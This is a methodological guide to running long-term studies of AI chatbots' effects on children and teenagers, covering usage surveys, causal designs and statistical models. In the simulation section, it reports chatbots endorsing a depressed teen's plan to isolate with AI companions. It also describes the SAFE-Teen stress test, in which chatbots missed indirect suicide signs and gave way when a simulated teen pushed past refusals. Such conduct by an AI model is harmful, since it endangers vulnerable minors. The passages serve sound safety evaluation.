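# How to run long-term studies of AI's effects on children and teenagers

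## What these studies must answer, and what is known so far

A longitudinal study measures the same people repeatedly. To study AI's effects on children and teenagers, researchers can follow a group for months or years, recording how they use AI chatbots and whether their mood, sleep, friendships or school results change. Chatbots are programs, such as ChatGPT, Gemini and Character.AI, that answer messages in ordinary language. Some are general assistants, and others are AI companions, which people use for friendship, romance or emotional support. The two overlap, since many teenagers take their worries to a general assistant.

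Surveys clearly show that many minors use these products, but hardly any studies have followed young users long enough to show how the products affect them.

### The basic terms, through one example

Take a 14-year-old girl who fell out with her friends last autumn, started telling a chatbot about it, and now confides in it most nights. She sleeps badly and seems low. Her parents want to know whether the chatbot is the reason.

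Her nightly conversations are the exposure, the thing whose effect a study examines. Her mood and sleep are outcomes, the things the exposure may change. Suppose a researcher questions her and a thousand other teenagers once. This is a cross-sectional study, and the most it can show is that teenagers who confide in chatbots are unhappier on average than those who don't. The chatbot may have made them unhappy, or they may have turned to it because they were already unhappy, which researchers call reverse causation. The quarrel may also have both made the girl miserable and left her with nobody else to talk to at night. It would then be a confounder, something that affects both the exposure and the outcome and so produces a misleading link between them.

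In a longitudinal study, the researcher would question the same teenagers repeatedly, say every six months. Each round is called a wave, and the group is called a cohort. With several waves, the researcher can see whether the confiding or the low mood came first, and can also compare the girl with herself over time. If she usually scores 8 on a depression questionnaire but 12 in the months when she uses the chatbot most, the four-point difference is a within-person change. Her temperament was the same in both periods, so it can't explain the change, but the quarrel still can. *Understanding the impact of smartphones and social media on children* (2026), a research review commissioned by the UK's Department for Science, Innovation and Technology, notes that longitudinal studies can show the order of events but need stronger methods to confirm a cause.

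The same scholars recommend two such methods. A natural experiment is an event outside the researchers' control that changes the exposure for some people and not for similar others. If the company behind the girl's chatbot closed it to under-16s in one country but not in the country next door, researchers could compare 14-year-olds in the two countries, where quarrels between friends are presumably about as common. In a randomised trial, researchers assign people to conditions by chance. They might toss a coin to decide which of several hundred volunteers get help to give up the chatbot for a month and which carry on as before. Because the assignment doesn't depend on whether a girl has quarrelled with her friends, with enough volunteers the two groups will contain about the same number of girls who have just lost their friends.

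All of these designs try to compare how the girl fared with the chatbot to how she would have fared over the same months without it, which nobody can observe. None will establish how the chatbot affected her in particular. The DSIT scholars distinguish harm to an individual child from the average effect across a population. An average effect close to zero is compatible with serious harm to a few children and a modest benefit to many.

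### How many minors use AI

Published figures run from a fifth of young people to nine tenths, mostly because they count different things.

The main source on the kind of use in the example is *AI Chatbot Use and Disclosure for Mental Health Among US Adolescents* (McBain, Cantor and colleagues, 2026), a survey by the research organisation RAND. In November 2025, RAND asked a nationally representative sample of 1,009 Americans aged 12 to 21 whether they had used chatbots for advice or help "when feeling sad, angry, nervous or stressed", and 19.2% said they had. The share was 13.1% in a similar survey a year earlier, according to RAND's *Nearly 1 in 5 U.S. Adolescents and Young Adults Use AI Chatbots* (2026). In the newer survey, 42.8% of those who had sought such advice did so at least monthly, 91.7% called it somewhat or very helpful, and 63.3% had told nobody, which will complicate any study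 that needs a parent's permission.

The 19.2% is too high for minors alone because it includes people aged 18 to 21, whose odds of reporting this use were 3.65 times those of 12-to-14-year-olds. The details about users rest on only about 194 people (19.2% of 1,009), so the 63.3% has a margin of error of roughly seven points either way. Users also already differed from non-users. Young people who had recently talked to a physician about their mental health had nearly twice the odds of consulting a chatbot about it, as one would expect if distress leads young people to chatbots.

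Maheux, Akre-Bhide and colleagues (2026), in *Generative Artificial Intelligence Applications Use Among US Youth*, used device records rather than self-reports. The records came from Aura, a commercial app that parents install to monitor a child's devices, and covered 6,488 US children aged 4 to 17 between September 2024 and April 2025. Aura logged typing through a special keyboard and, for ChatGPT only, internet traffic. Overall, 31.9% of the children had used a generative AI app at least once. The share was 5.6% at ages 4 to 7, 9.4% at 8 to 9, 20.5% at 10 to 12, 42.0% at 13 to 14 and 50.4% at 15 to 17. ChatGPT was by far the most used app, though makers marketed seven of the 17 most used apps as companions.

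Most of these children barely used the apps. The median among users was 0.18 minutes (eleven seconds) a day and the mean was 2.37 minutes, while the heaviest user averaged nearly three hours a day. A cohort of ordinary children will therefore contain very few who resemble the girl in the example. The sample includes only families who chose a monitoring app, and the researchers knew nothing about most of the children except their year of birth. (The section on measurement discusses how accurate such records are.) *Generative Artificial Intelligence Use and Adolescent Mental Health* (Nagata, Hur and colleagues, 2026) cites the 31.9% as the share of young people who report daily use, but it is the share whose devices showed any use at all.

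The most recent figures come from a nationally representative survey of 1,211 people aged 9 to 17, published in October 2026 by Common Sense Media (2026), an American nonprofit that rates media for families and campaigns for children's safety online. It was the nonprofit's first general media census to include AI, and 65% of those surveyed had used AI in their free time. The Youth AI Safety Institute's *Almost half of tweens have used an AI chatbot or companion* (2026) gives figures by age of 36% for 9-year-olds, 55% for 11-year-olds and 73% for 13-year-olds, although the most popular chatbots require users to be at least 13. Nearly half of teenagers (47%) and a quarter of 9-to-12-year-olds (26%) used AI at least weekly.

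Yet in June Common Sense Media (2026) had reported much higher use in a separate survey of 1,204 children of the same ages, with 86% using AI, nearly a quarter of them every day. The most likely reason for the gap is that the October figure covers only free time, while the June survey covered AI use in general, including homework. Engadget's *Nearly one-third of teens use AI chatbots daily* takes its headline figure from a Pew Research poll of 1,458 US teenagers aged 13 to 17 in autumn 2025. NPR's *Nearly 2 out of 3 teens and tweens use AI chatbots* (2026) reports that 90% of 5,500 pupils aged 9 to 17 told the JED Foundation, a mental health charity, that they had used a chatbot.

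Estimates of time disagree even more. Children in the October survey who had used AI the day before spent about an hour on it, against eleven seconds a day in the device records. The device figure is an average over every recorded day, presumably mostly days without any use, for anyone who had ever opened such an app. The records also count mainly time spent typing. Anyone planning a study has to decide which of these quantities to treat as the exposure.

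The JED researchers also asked the 5,500 pupils about their mental health. Those who turned to AI when in distress were more likely to report poor wellbeing and a history of suicidal thoughts and attempts. As with the 14-year-old, the direction of cause is unclear. Kayla Anderson, who directs the foundation's research, told NPR that the data cannot show whether AI use contributes to the distress or students already in distress turn to AI.

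### What simulated children can show

Some researchers study chatbots without involving children, most simply by opening an account with a child's age and typing what a child might type. Nagata and colleagues cite a test of companion and emotional-support chatbots in which 90% backed a fictional depressed adolescent's plan to withdraw from people and talk only to AI companions.

In a newer method, a second language model plays the child and replies to each of the chatbot's messages. *The Age of Curiosity Meets the Age of AI* (Arif, Borah and Mihalcea, 2026) used a model to play a child aged 7 to 11 for five turns. Three human annotators checked 100 of the model's questions and rated 70% clearly child-like, 26% slightly off and 4% not child-like.

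*SAFE-Teen* (Mock, Chen and colleagues, 2026) did the same for ages 13 to 17. Clinicians wrote 106 scenarios on topics such as self-harm, medication and attachment to the chatbot, and a model played the teenager in 32,555 conversations, each up to 20 exchanges long, with 18 chatbots. When a chatbot offered outside help or refused a request, the researchers continued the conversation in separate copies, with the teenager accepting in one and resisting in another. Another model graded the transcripts on 22 safety criteria. In a check on 30 conversations, its verdicts matched the clinicians' majority view 91% of the time, but most of those verdicts concerned whether a criterion applied, and agreement on the quality of the chatbots' replies was weaker.

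The chatbots failed 43.3% of the applicable criteria, or 24.9% when an added instruction said that the user was 13 to 17 and that safety came first. These figures are not the share of conversations that went wrong, because one bad branch was enough to fail a criterion for the whole scenario. The instruction cut the failure rate on emotional dependence from 54% to 15%, but the rate for responding to indirect signs of suicide risk was still 52%. Without the instruction, failure rates on mental health diagnosis, medication and substance misuse rose by 10 to 12 points when a teenager pushed back against a refusal.

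Simulations like these are useful because no ethics committee would let researchers put a suicidal 14-year-old in front of 18 chatbots to see which ones reply badly. Researchers can also rerun a simulation the week a company releases a new model. But simulations only measure what chatbots write, and several other things have to happen before a bad reply changes a child.

For a chatbot's reply to affect a real child, she has to receive it and take it to heart. The clinicians chose dangerous situations on purpose, so the 52% failure rate doesn't show how often girls like the one in the example meet such a failure. Whether she takes the reply to heart depends on her age and on the people around her. A scenario can mention a mother, but the simulation has no mother who might see the screen and book a doctor's appointment. The simulation also lasts only 20 exchanges, and the teenager in it is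 always 14. The real girl will be 16 by the fifth six-monthly wave, and by then she may have made up with her friends and lost interest in the chatbot, or she may have come to rely on it for every decision.

In a simulation, researchers start every conversation, but the girl chooses each night whether to open the app, and those choices determine how much she uses it. She might lose an hour of sleep a night because she likes talking to a chatbot whose every reply is kind and sensible, even though it might score well on safety criteria. A rude chatbot might do no lasting damage because she deletes it.

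Finally, a long-term study has to measure an outcome, and a language model playing a teenager has no sleep or friendships that could be affected. Researchers could instruct it to fill in a depression questionnaire after the last exchange, but the score would reflect what its training leads it to write about unhappy teenagers rather than measure a real teenager's mood. Mock and colleagues acknowledge that their conversations involve no real adolescents and do not capture long-term use, and that no adolescents checked whether the replies seemed realistic.

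### The missing evidence

The UK government's *Feasibility Study of Methods and Data to Understand the Impact of Smartphones* (2025), the full report behind the DSIT summary, gives the clearest statement of what is missing. A team led by the psychologist Amy Orben carried out an umbrella review, which is a review of existing reviews. The team searched three databases for systematic reviews, meaning reviews with a search strategy fixed in advance, on time spent with social media, smartphones or AI chat applications and the mental health or wellbeing of people aged 10 to 19. They found seven reviews on social media, six of them of critically low quality, and none on AI chat applications.

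That finding covers only reviews, so a single good study would not have counted. The search stopped at 1 January 2025, about two years after ChatGPT's release, and reviews come out some time after the studies they summarise. Orben and colleagues also left out work on "problematic" use, which they considered poorly defined, but which is the subject of a good deal of the research on young people and chatbots. They add that a lack of good evidence is not evidence of no harm.

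No systematic review of this question appears to have been published by early December 2026, though several cover neighbouring questions. Hashmati, Skoog and colleagues (2026), in *Friend or Therapist?*, systematically reviewed research on chatbots and young people's mental health, including whether the chatbot serves as friend or therapist and how its avatar is designed. A September 2026 review by Nagata and colleagues is the closest in subject, but it is a narrative review, without the fixed search of a systematic one. Most of the evidence they gathered is cross-sectional. On anxiety and depression, they describe only one longitudinal study of adolescents, carried out in China, and its results are covered in the discussion of cause and effect below. *Conversational AI and Personal Growth*, a May 2026 review that is not confined to children, also notes that almost no longitudinal studies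 are long enough to detect developmental change.

A researcher may question people only once, after they have talked to an AI companion for a year, and report on "long-term users". *A critical narrative synthesis of psychological correlates, measurement, and reported findings* points out that participants' long experience of a platform does not make such a study longitudinal. The sample also leaves out everyone who tried the companion and gave it up, perhaps because it made them feel worse.

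Researchers know how to study young people's use of technology over time. The scoping review *Everyday Digital Technology Use and Youth Health* covers 267 longitudinal studies published between 2014 and 2024, most of them about internet browsing, social media or gaming. *AI chatbots and youth suicide risk*, published in August 2026, outlines comparable studies for chatbots. These would follow young users over time and measure their chatbot use, suicidal thoughts and behaviour, symptoms and use of treatment, often enough to catch changes within the same person. They would track treatment because a teenager who confides in a chatbot may put off seeing a professional.

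## Choosing the question and the design

To be answerable, a question has to specify one kind of AI use, one outcome, an age group, a period and a comparison. For example, a study could ask whether 13-to-15-year-olds who start confiding in a chatbot are more depressed a year later than they would otherwise have been. No study can answer "Is AI bad for children?", because AI includes both homework helpers and simulated boyfriends, and harm can mean anything from a lost hour of sleep to suicide.

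Mansfield, Ghai and colleagues (2025), in *From Social Media to Artificial Intelligence*, blame vague questions for part of the confusion about social media. Many researchers estimated the effect of "screen time" on "mental health" without defining either term, and their results disagreed. The UK government feasibility study makes an analogy with road safety, where the total distance people drive may be a poor guide to their risk of an accident. Speeding is a better guide, and lawmakers can act on it.

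### Rare severe harm and average effects

Cohort studies and trials are mostly useful to a minister deciding whether to restrict chatbots for everyone under 16. A coroner asking whether a chatbot contributed to one girl's death needs different evidence.

Suppose one teenager in 1,000 goes to hospital after a suicide attempt each year, and confiding in a chatbot doubles the risk. In a cohort of 2,000 teenagers, of whom 200 confide in one, the chatbots would cause one extra case every five years, too few to distinguish from chance. Average scores would also hide the harm. If 1% of users got worse by one standard deviation (a measure of how widely scores vary) and the rest stayed the same, the users' average would move by only 0.01 standard deviations.

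For severe harms, Orben and colleagues suggest a reporting system like the UK's Yellow Card scheme, which collects reports of suspected side effects of medicines. Young people, parents, teachers and health workers could report a harm online, and staff would assess how serious it was, whether the technology caused it and whether a regulator should act. Researchers can spot a danger quickly from such reports, but they can't tell how common it is, because nobody reports the conversations that went well.

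When an outcome is rare, researchers can learn more from a case-control study than from a cohort study. They might start with 200 teenagers who went to hospital after a suicide attempt, find similar teenagers who have made no attempt, and compare the two groups' earlier use of chatbots. If there were one such case per 1,000 teenagers a year, a cohort would need 200,000 members to produce 200 cases in a year. Reverse causation remains a problem, because suicidal thoughts may have led some of the teenagers to use chatbots.

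Governments can act on severe harm without waiting for evidence of an average effect. The UK government study points out that whole lines of medicines have been taken off the market because of a handful of severe reactions.

### Defining the exposure

Mansfield and colleagues expect self-reported hours of AI use to be an even worse measure than self-reported hours of social media use, because AI is becoming part of the apps that children already use at home and at school. A boy who looks up a football score may read an AI-written answer without knowing it. A usable definition of AI use therefore has to specify the product, the purpose, the intensity and the child's age.

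Product and purpose need separate entries because one app can serve several purposes. The 14-year-old from the first section may ask ChatGPT about chemistry at six o'clock and about her quarrel at eleven, and we have little reason to expect both conversations to affect her mood in the same way. A study of "ChatGPT users" would average the two effects. A study of "companion app users" would leave her out, even though she talks to a chatbot about her personal life.

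Researchers who measure intensity of use need a threshold that enough children reach, because most of the children in the device records described earlier barely opened the apps. They also can't assume that twice the use does twice the harm, since that is still disputed even for social media. Age matters because a 9-year-old and a 16-year-old may take the same AI reply very differently. Age may also determine which version of the product a child gets, if the company runs a restricted one for minors.

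The definition also determines the comparison. Few teenagers will avoid AI altogether, so the realistic alternative is "does not confide in a chatbot" rather than "no AI". The effect will still depend on what the girl would otherwise do at eleven at night, which might be sleeping, ringing her sister or scrolling through her former friends' photographs.

### When the product changes during the study

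Unlike a car of a given make and model, a social media platform differs from user to user and from month to month. According to the UK government study, this makes evidence about platforms hard to accumulate. Chatbots can change even more abruptly, because when a company replaces the underlying model, every later conversation may be warmer, blunter or quicker to suggest seeing a doctor.

Suppose a cohort answers questionnaires every March and September, and the AI company updates its model in June. By September, every user in the cohort has the new model, is six months older and has just gone back to school. If their depression scores rise, the researchers can't tell which change was responsible. They would do better to spread each wave over six months, with a sixth of the cohort answering each month. They could then compare users who answered in May with users of the same age who answered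 in July, and use non-users' answers from those months to account for exams and holidays.

They also need to track which version of a chatbot participants are using. At each wave, they should record the date, the product, whether the account is free or paid, which model the app names, whether settings for minors were on and whether the chatbot remembered earlier conversations. Companies may not announce every change, so the team should also send the same scripted messages to the main chatbots every month and keep the replies. The simulated teenagers from the first section would be useful for this. If the replies shift sharply between April and May, the researchers will know roughly when the chatbot changed, even if the company never mentioned it.

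Each result is specific to the model versions and dates studied, so an estimate that pools two years of data describes the mixture of models that children used in those years. If the sample is large enough, researchers should also report results separately for the periods before and after a major update. It helps to define the exposure by features that will outlast a single model, such as whether a chatbot remembers what a child confided last week. Findings about such features may still apply to next year's products, even if findings about one version do not.

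### Outcomes and the smallest effect that matters

Mansfield and colleagues recommend starting from questions that don't treat all AI as a problem. Measuring outcomes that can get better or worse, such as loneliness, sleep, time with friends and school results, lets researchers find benefits as well as harms. Questionnaires on "problematic use" are less suitable because many of their questions ask about distress or loss of control, so high scorers are likely to look unwell. The UK government study cites smartphone research in which the link between use and poor mental health was considerably weaker when researchers measured use by recorded time instead of a problematic use questionnaire.

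The outcome also has to suit the length of time the study covers. Mood can shift within minutes of a conversation, but friendships and exam results take months or years to change.

Before they see any data, researchers should decide how large an effect would matter. Statistical significance can't settle this, because a trivial difference can be significant in a very large study and a serious one may not be in a small study. The PHQ-9, a standard depression questionnaire, runs from 0 to 27, and most of its severity bands are five points wide. If one user in five got worse by five points and the others stayed the same, the average would rise by one point. Most parents would want to know about that, so one point is a defensible threshold. If the cohort's scores have a standard deviation of 5 points, a one-point rise equals 0.2 standard deviations.

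Now suppose that users score 0.3 points higher than non-users, with a 95% confidence interval (roughly, the range of effects compatible with the data) from −0.2 to 0.8. The researchers can conclude that any average effect is too small to matter by their own standard. If the interval ran from −0.9 to 1.5, they could not tell whether there was an average effect large enough to matter. Neither result is statistically significant, and a careless writer would report both as "no effect".

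### The target trial

The epidemiologists Miguel Hernán and James Robins devised a framework for turning such decisions into a design. As *Reporting of Observational Studies Explicitly Aiming to Emulate Randomized Trials* explains, researchers first write the protocol for a "target trial", the randomised trial that would answer their question, and then imitate it as closely as they can with observational data.

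The target trial can be one that nobody could run. *Enhancing causal inference in population-based neuroimaging data in children and adolescents* gives the example of a trial of how persistent binge drinking, defined as five or more drinks on an occasion, affects the brains of 12- and 13-year-olds. No ethics committee would approve it, but researchers can compare adolescents in existing cohorts who drink like this with others who don't.

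Writing out the protocol helps researchers notice mistakes. If they wait a year and then sort teenagers into those who confided in a chatbot all year and those who didn't, a boy who started in January, felt worse and stopped in February would count as a non-user, and the chatbot would look safer than it is. In a trial, he would stay in the group he joined in January. A good imitation of a trial also sorts teenagers by what they did at the start.

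The table fully specifies the question at the beginning of this section. It is designed for a cohort whose members answer a short monthly questionnaire about their chatbot use, mood and recent events.

| Component | Ideal trial | Imitation with cohort data |
|---|---|---|
| Eligibility | Ages 13 to 15, with access to a general-purpose chatbot but no confiding in any chatbot about personal problems in the past three months. Teenagers with depression can take part. | The same, judged from the monthly checks. Teenagers can enter in any month in which they qualify. |
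| Conditions compared | Chance decides who confides in the chatbot on at least four days in the next four weeks and who does not confide at all in those weeks. Afterwards, everyone does as they like. | The same two groups, but the teenagers choose. Those who confide on one to three days enter neither group. |
| Start of follow-up | The day of random assignment | The day of the monthly check at which the teenager qualifies |
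| Outcome | PHQ-9 score. Secondary outcomes are loneliness, sleep and the number of people the teenager confides in. | The same |
| Duration | 12 months, so that the first and last scores come from the same point in the school year | The same |
| Analysis | Difference between the groups' average scores at 12 months, whether or not the teenagers kept to their condition after the first four weeks. The threshold is one point in either direction. | The same, after adjustment for calendar month, chatbot version, age, sex, family income and what the teenager had reported by the starting day about mood, loneliness, sleep, quarrels, bullying and treatment |

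Because teenagers can enter in any month, the imitated trial is a series of small trials, each with its own starting date. Researchers can pool them, or compare those that began before a model update with those that began after it. In the analysis, they have to account for the same teenager possibly appearing in several trials.

The study includes teenagers with depression because they may be the most affected. Orben and colleagues note that studies often exclude young people at risk, who use the technology anyway. The researchers adjust only for answers given before the confiding began, because any later loss of sleep may be part of the chatbot's effect. The comparison leaves out teenagers who confided on one to three days, so it would miss a girl who felt worse after her second conversation and stopped. The researchers should therefore repeat the analysis with any confiding counted as a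 start.

The greatest weakness of imitating a randomized trial is that teenagers decide for themselves whether to confide in a chatbot, rather than being assigned at random. A quarrel two days after the monthly check could both lower a girl's mood and lead her to confide in the chatbot. Adjusting for her earlier answers would not remove the quarrel's influence, because she gave them before it happened.

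The review that explains Hernán and Robins's framework examined 200 such imitations and found that researchers often describe them poorly. Methodologists responded in 2025 with the TARGET guideline. *Improving reporting of observational studies of interventions* describes it as a 21-item checklist for studies that, like this one, imitate an individually randomised trial and adjust for confounders at the start. Lumbard (2025) announced in *Raising the bar for causal inference* that the journal *PLOS Medicine* now asks for it. A study can meet every item and still be wrong, and *Identifying and avoiding design related biases in observational studies* warns against using the checklist to score quality.

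### How the UK study rated seven methods

DSIT wanted causal evidence within two to three years. Orben and colleagues rated seven methods with that deadline in mind. Their test question was how removing social media, completely or only in certain places or at certain times, affects the mental health of children and adolescents.

| Method | Causal strength | Feasible in 2–3 years | Flexibility | Ethical concern | Cost |
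|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Systematic reviews | Low | High | Low | Low | Low |
| Interviews and other qualitative methods | Low | High | High | Low | Low |
| Analysis of existing national data | Medium | High | Medium | Low | Low |
| Adding new data to existing cohorts | Medium/high | Medium | Medium | Medium | High |
| Momentary surveys (several short questionnaires a day) | Medium/high | High | High | Low | Medium |
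| Natural experiments | High | Medium | Low | Low | Low |
| Randomised trials | High | Medium | Low | High | High |

Flexibility here means how well a method copes with changes in policy and technology. The causal strength rating for natural experiments drops to low if no suitable event occurs, and the ethical concern rating for trials falls if they are short and purely digital. Some ratings also differ elsewhere in the study, where the ethical risk is medium for momentary surveys and high for adding digital records to cohorts. Estimated costs range from £250,000 for a review to £4 million for a large trial.

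The team favoured natural experiments and randomised trials because in both, exposure depends largely on something other than the teenager's own choice. It recommended funding both, since their weaknesses differ. Natural experiments are cheap and raise few ethical problems, but researchers have to wait for a suitable event and need outcome data from before it. In a trial, researchers can choose the question, but trials are expensive, tend to attract families who already want to cut down on AI use, and are often too short to show long-term effects.

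The experts were less united than the recommendation suggests. At a workshop held for the study, attendees voted on which of four approaches was most likely to produce causal evidence in time. Experiments received 15 votes, theory-building 13, and natural experiments and analysis of existing data 10 each.

The team left new cohorts out of the table because it judged that none could deliver results by DSIT's deadline, so their absence is not a judgment on their value. Winning a grant can take more than a year. Three waves six months apart take another year, and analysis and writing take a further 18 months, so the total exceeds three years, not counting recruitment. For the longer term, the DSIT summary recommends investing in better measures of technology use within the UK's existing large cohorts.

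### Whether the ranking holds for AI

Random assignment protects against confounding in studies of AI, as it does in studies of any other product. Trials may even suit AI companions better than social media, because giving up a chatbot doesn't separate a teenager from her friends. A teenager who gives up Instagram on her own may lose touch with friends who stay on it, and that loss becomes part of the trial's result.

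Speed and flexibility are more of a problem, because both favoured methods rated low on flexibility and AI products change faster than social media. Orben and colleagues thought it would be extremely difficult to have a large trial ready within two years, and by then teenagers may be using different chatbots. A short trial that changes one feature, such as the chatbot's memory, is less likely to be out of date. Another option is a platform trial, which lets researchers add new conditions to a protocol that an ethics committee has already approved but needs a large upfront investment.

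Rapid change creates opportunities for natural experiments, since any major update, new age limit or withdrawn feature could serve as one. But researchers can use such an event only if somebody was already measuring the right outcomes, and companies may give no warning. School and health records rarely capture loneliness or a few weeks of low mood, so natural experiments on AI come close to requiring a cohort of teenagers who are measured frequently. The UK study ranked natural experiments among its top two methods and recommends attaching them to longitudinal studies that are already running.

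Existing cohorts could fill part of the gap sooner. Where a service keeps dated chat histories, cohort members could share conversations from before the researchers thought to ask about AI, and the researchers could match those conversations with depression scores from the same months. Orben and colleagues gave such retrospective records top priority among ways to improve existing cohorts. Systematic reviews are listed as quick and cheap in the table, but they would have almost nothing to review on the long-term effects of AI.

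A new cohort study of AI is therefore worth starting, even though it would miss a two-year deadline. It should have monthly checks from the start, and advance ethical approval for short trials and for extra questionnaires after a sudden product change. Some of the chatbots its members use in the first year will be gone by the time the main results appear, but the team will have measured the same teenagers before and after each change, which nobody can do retrospectively.

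## Separating the effect of AI from the reasons children use it

Measuring teenagers repeatedly doesn't remove the problem that they choose for themselves whether to confide in a chatbot.

### A link that AI did not cause

In a hypothetical group of 1,000 children, 300 are lonely. Of the lonely children, 60% use AI companions, compared with 20% of the others. Over the next year, 30% of the lonely children and 10% of the others become depressed, and within each group the rate is the same for users and non-users.

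| | Users | Users who become depressed | Non-users | Non-users who become depressed |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Lonely (300) | 180 | 54 (30%) | 120 | 36 (30%) |
| Not lonely (700) | 140 | 14 (10%) | 560 | 56 (10%) |
| All (1,000) | 320 | 68 (21.3%) | 680 | 92 (13.5%) |

Users are about one and a half times as likely as non-users to become depressed, although the companions have no effect on anyone. The gap exists because 56% of users are lonely, compared with 18% of non-users. A longitudinal study would find this gap and would show the use coming before the depression.

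This is more than enough to produce the links found in real surveys. *Generative AI Use and Depressive Symptoms Among US Adults*, a survey of 20,847 people, found 30% higher odds of at least moderate depression among daily users, compared with 72% higher odds among users in the invented example.

The example assumes that loneliness strongly increases children's use of AI. *I am here for you* (2025) supports the general idea. It found that chatbots with a friend-like manner appealed especially to socially and emotionally vulnerable adolescents, though this appeal may not lead to more use. *Youth and emotional vulnerability predict chatbot appeal* found a correlation of only 0.11 between loneliness and people's ease with chatbots, and no significant correlation between loneliness and how often they used them. The correlation between loneliness and use in the table is 0.39. Researchers should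 therefore measure how strongly loneliness predicts use among the children they study, since a weaker link would produce a smaller false effect.

Reverse causation can also remain a problem when waves are six months apart. Suppose a boy's mood starts to sink in February, he turns to a chatbot in March, and by September he is clearly depressed. If the waves fall in March and September, the data will show chatbot use first and depression second.

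### Adjusting for earlier answers

The simplest remedy is to compare users with non-users who are equally lonely. Among the lonely children in the table, 30% of users and 30% of non-users become depressed, so the false effect disappears. Regression makes the same adjustment for many confounders at once.

Adjustment works only if the researchers have accurately measured everything important that affects both use and mood. Suppose their questionnaire misclassifies a third of the lonely children as "not lonely". The "not lonely" group now contains 200 users, 32 of whom become depressed (16.0%), and 600 non-users, 68 of whom do (11.3%). Even after the researchers adjust for loneliness, the companions still look harmful.

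An earlier depression score is probably the most useful variable to adjust for, because it already reflects many causes of depression that the researchers didn't ask about.

### Comparing teenagers with themselves

Researchers who repeat the same questionnaire over time often use a cross-lagged panel model. It uses each teenager's depression and chatbot use at one wave to predict both at the next. The link from earlier use to later depression is meant to capture the effect of AI, and the link from earlier depression to later use is meant to capture reverse causation. Results are usually reported as standardised coefficients. A coefficient of 0.10 for the first link means that, among teenagers with the same earlier depression score, those whose use was one standard deviation higher later scored 0.10 standard deviations higher on depression, on average.

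A model that predicts a girl's next depression score from her current score and her chatbot use can show an effect of use that doesn't exist. A single depression score only roughly measures how low she usually feels. If teenagers with a gloomy temperament also tend to like chatbots, her use also reflects her temperament, so it helps predict her next score even if it does nothing to her. Suppose depression scores correlate 0.6 from one wave to the next, and use and depression correlate 0.3, both within and across waves, purely because of temperament. The model would then estimate the effect of use as (0.3 − 0.6 × 0.3) / (1 − 0.3²), or 0.13, although the true effect is zero. Many published coefficients in this field are smaller than 0.13.

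Ellen Hamaker, Rebecca Kuiper and Raoul Grasman proposed an alternative in 2015, the random-intercept cross-lagged panel model. It splits a teenager's use (U) and depression (D) at wave t into three parts:

Uₜ = average use at wave t + S + uₜ

Dₜ = average depression at wave t + T + dₜ

S is how far this teenager's use usually lies above or below the average, and T is the same for her depression. These are the random intercepts, and they may be correlated. The small letters are her departures from her own usual level at that wave. Only these departures can affect each other over time:

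dₜ = p·dₜ₋₁ + q·uₜ₋₁ + an unexplained part

uₜ = r·uₜ₋₁ + s·dₜ₋₁ + an unexplained part

The coefficient q shows whether a girl who has used a chatbot more than is usual for her tends to be more depressed than usual at the next wave. Reverse causation appears in s. In the earlier calculation with gloomy temperaments, S and T would be correlated and q would correctly be zero.

The model needs at least three waves of data. Two waves of two measures give ten variances and covariances, but the model has at least thirteen unknowns to estimate from them. Three waves give 21 variances and covariances for 20 unknowns, which is barely enough.

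Psychologists still disagree about when to use the newer model. Ulrich Orth and colleagues defended the older one in 2021, partly because the newer one discards differences between people that may be of interest. For example, a boy who has confided in a chatbot every night since before the first wave, and is unhappier because of it, has a high S and a high T, so the newer model counts the harm as a stable trait. Richard Lucas replied in *Why the Cross-Lagged Panel Model Is Almost Never the Right Choice* (2023) with simulations in which the older model regularly produced false effects when people differed in stable ways. Oliver Lüdtke and Alexander Robitzsch have criticised the newer model because it removes only confounders whose influence stays constant, so one whose influence changes from wave to wave can still bias the result.

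The newer model is the better default for studying AI, because temperament is such an obvious reason for confiding in a chatbot. Orth's objection is also easier to meet here than in most fields, because researchers can recruit children at 10, before most of them have confided in a chatbot, and observe the harm as it builds up. But neither model accounts for passing events such as the 14-year-old's quarrel. The time between waves also matters, because if a bad conversation lowers her mood for a week, annual questionnaires will almost certainly miss the effect, whichever model is used.

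### Siblings, impossible effects and hidden causes

Suppose the girl has a 13-year-old brother who never confides in chatbots. They share parents, a home and a family income, so none of these can explain why she is more depressed than he is. Comparing siblings rules out every cause they share, including ones nobody thought to measure.

A sibling comparison assumes that nothing except AI use made the siblings differ. That assumption fails if, for example, a girl turned to a chatbot after a quarrel that didn't involve her brother. Thomas Frisell and colleagues showed in 2012 that a sibling comparison can be more biased than a comparison of unrelated people. Once the causes that siblings share are removed, individual causes account for more of the remaining difference in use, and errors in measuring that use distort the result more. Siblings may also affect each other, as when the girl stops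 talking to her brother once she has the chatbot. Only pairs who differ in their use are informative, and a cohort of several thousand children may contain very few of them.

A negative control outcome is an outcome that the exposure could not have affected. If the two are linked anyway, something else explains the link. Lisa Jackson and colleagues used one in 2006 to check studies of flu vaccine in older Americans. Before the flu season began, vaccinated people were 61% less likely to die than unvaccinated people. The vaccine could not have protected them from flu that wasn't yet circulating, so they must have been healthier to start with.

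A good way to check for confounding in chatbot studies is to compare children's school absence in the year before they first used a chatbot with that of their classmates. If future users were already missing more school, they were probably having difficulties before they started using chatbots. Schools already hold these records, so the check is inexpensive. It can detect only confounders that also affect absence, so finding no difference doesn't rule out others, such as a recent quarrel.

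Researchers can also calculate how strong a hidden confounder would have to be to explain their result. Tyler VanderWeele and Peng Ding proposed a measure of this in 2017, called the E-value. If RR is the risk among users divided by the risk among non-users, then

E = RR + √(RR × (RR − 1))

In the table, RR is 1.57 and E is 2.5. To explain the whole gap, a confounder would need to be about 2.5 times as common among users as among non-users and multiply the risk of depression by 2.5. It can be weaker on one side if it is stronger on the other. Loneliness is 3.2 times as common among users and triples the risk, so it is strong enough to explain the gap.

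Confounders can explain away small effects much more easily. A standardised coefficient of 0.09 gives an E-value of about 1.4 by VanderWeele and Ding's approximate conversion, and bullying or a few weeks of bad sleep could plausibly be a confounder that strong. The E-value can't show whether such a confounder exists, so researchers still have to consider which ones are likely.

### Lessons from social media cohorts

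Researchers have applied many of these methods to social media, with far larger samples than any chatbot study has had, and they still disagree about its effects.

*The association between adolescent well-being and digital technology use* (Amy Orben and Andrew Przybylski, 2019) started one of the main disputes. It used three large surveys with 355,358 participants, mostly teenagers, in the US and the UK. Analysts of such surveys have to choose which questions count as wellbeing, which count as technology use and what to adjust for. One survey alone allowed more than 600 million different analyses. Orben and Przybylski ran tens of thousands across the three surveys and examined the full range of results, a method called specification curve analysis. The median coefficients ranged from −0.005 to −0.035. Technology use explained at most 0.4% of the variation in wellbeing, and regularly eating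 potatoes had a nearly equal negative association with wellbeing.

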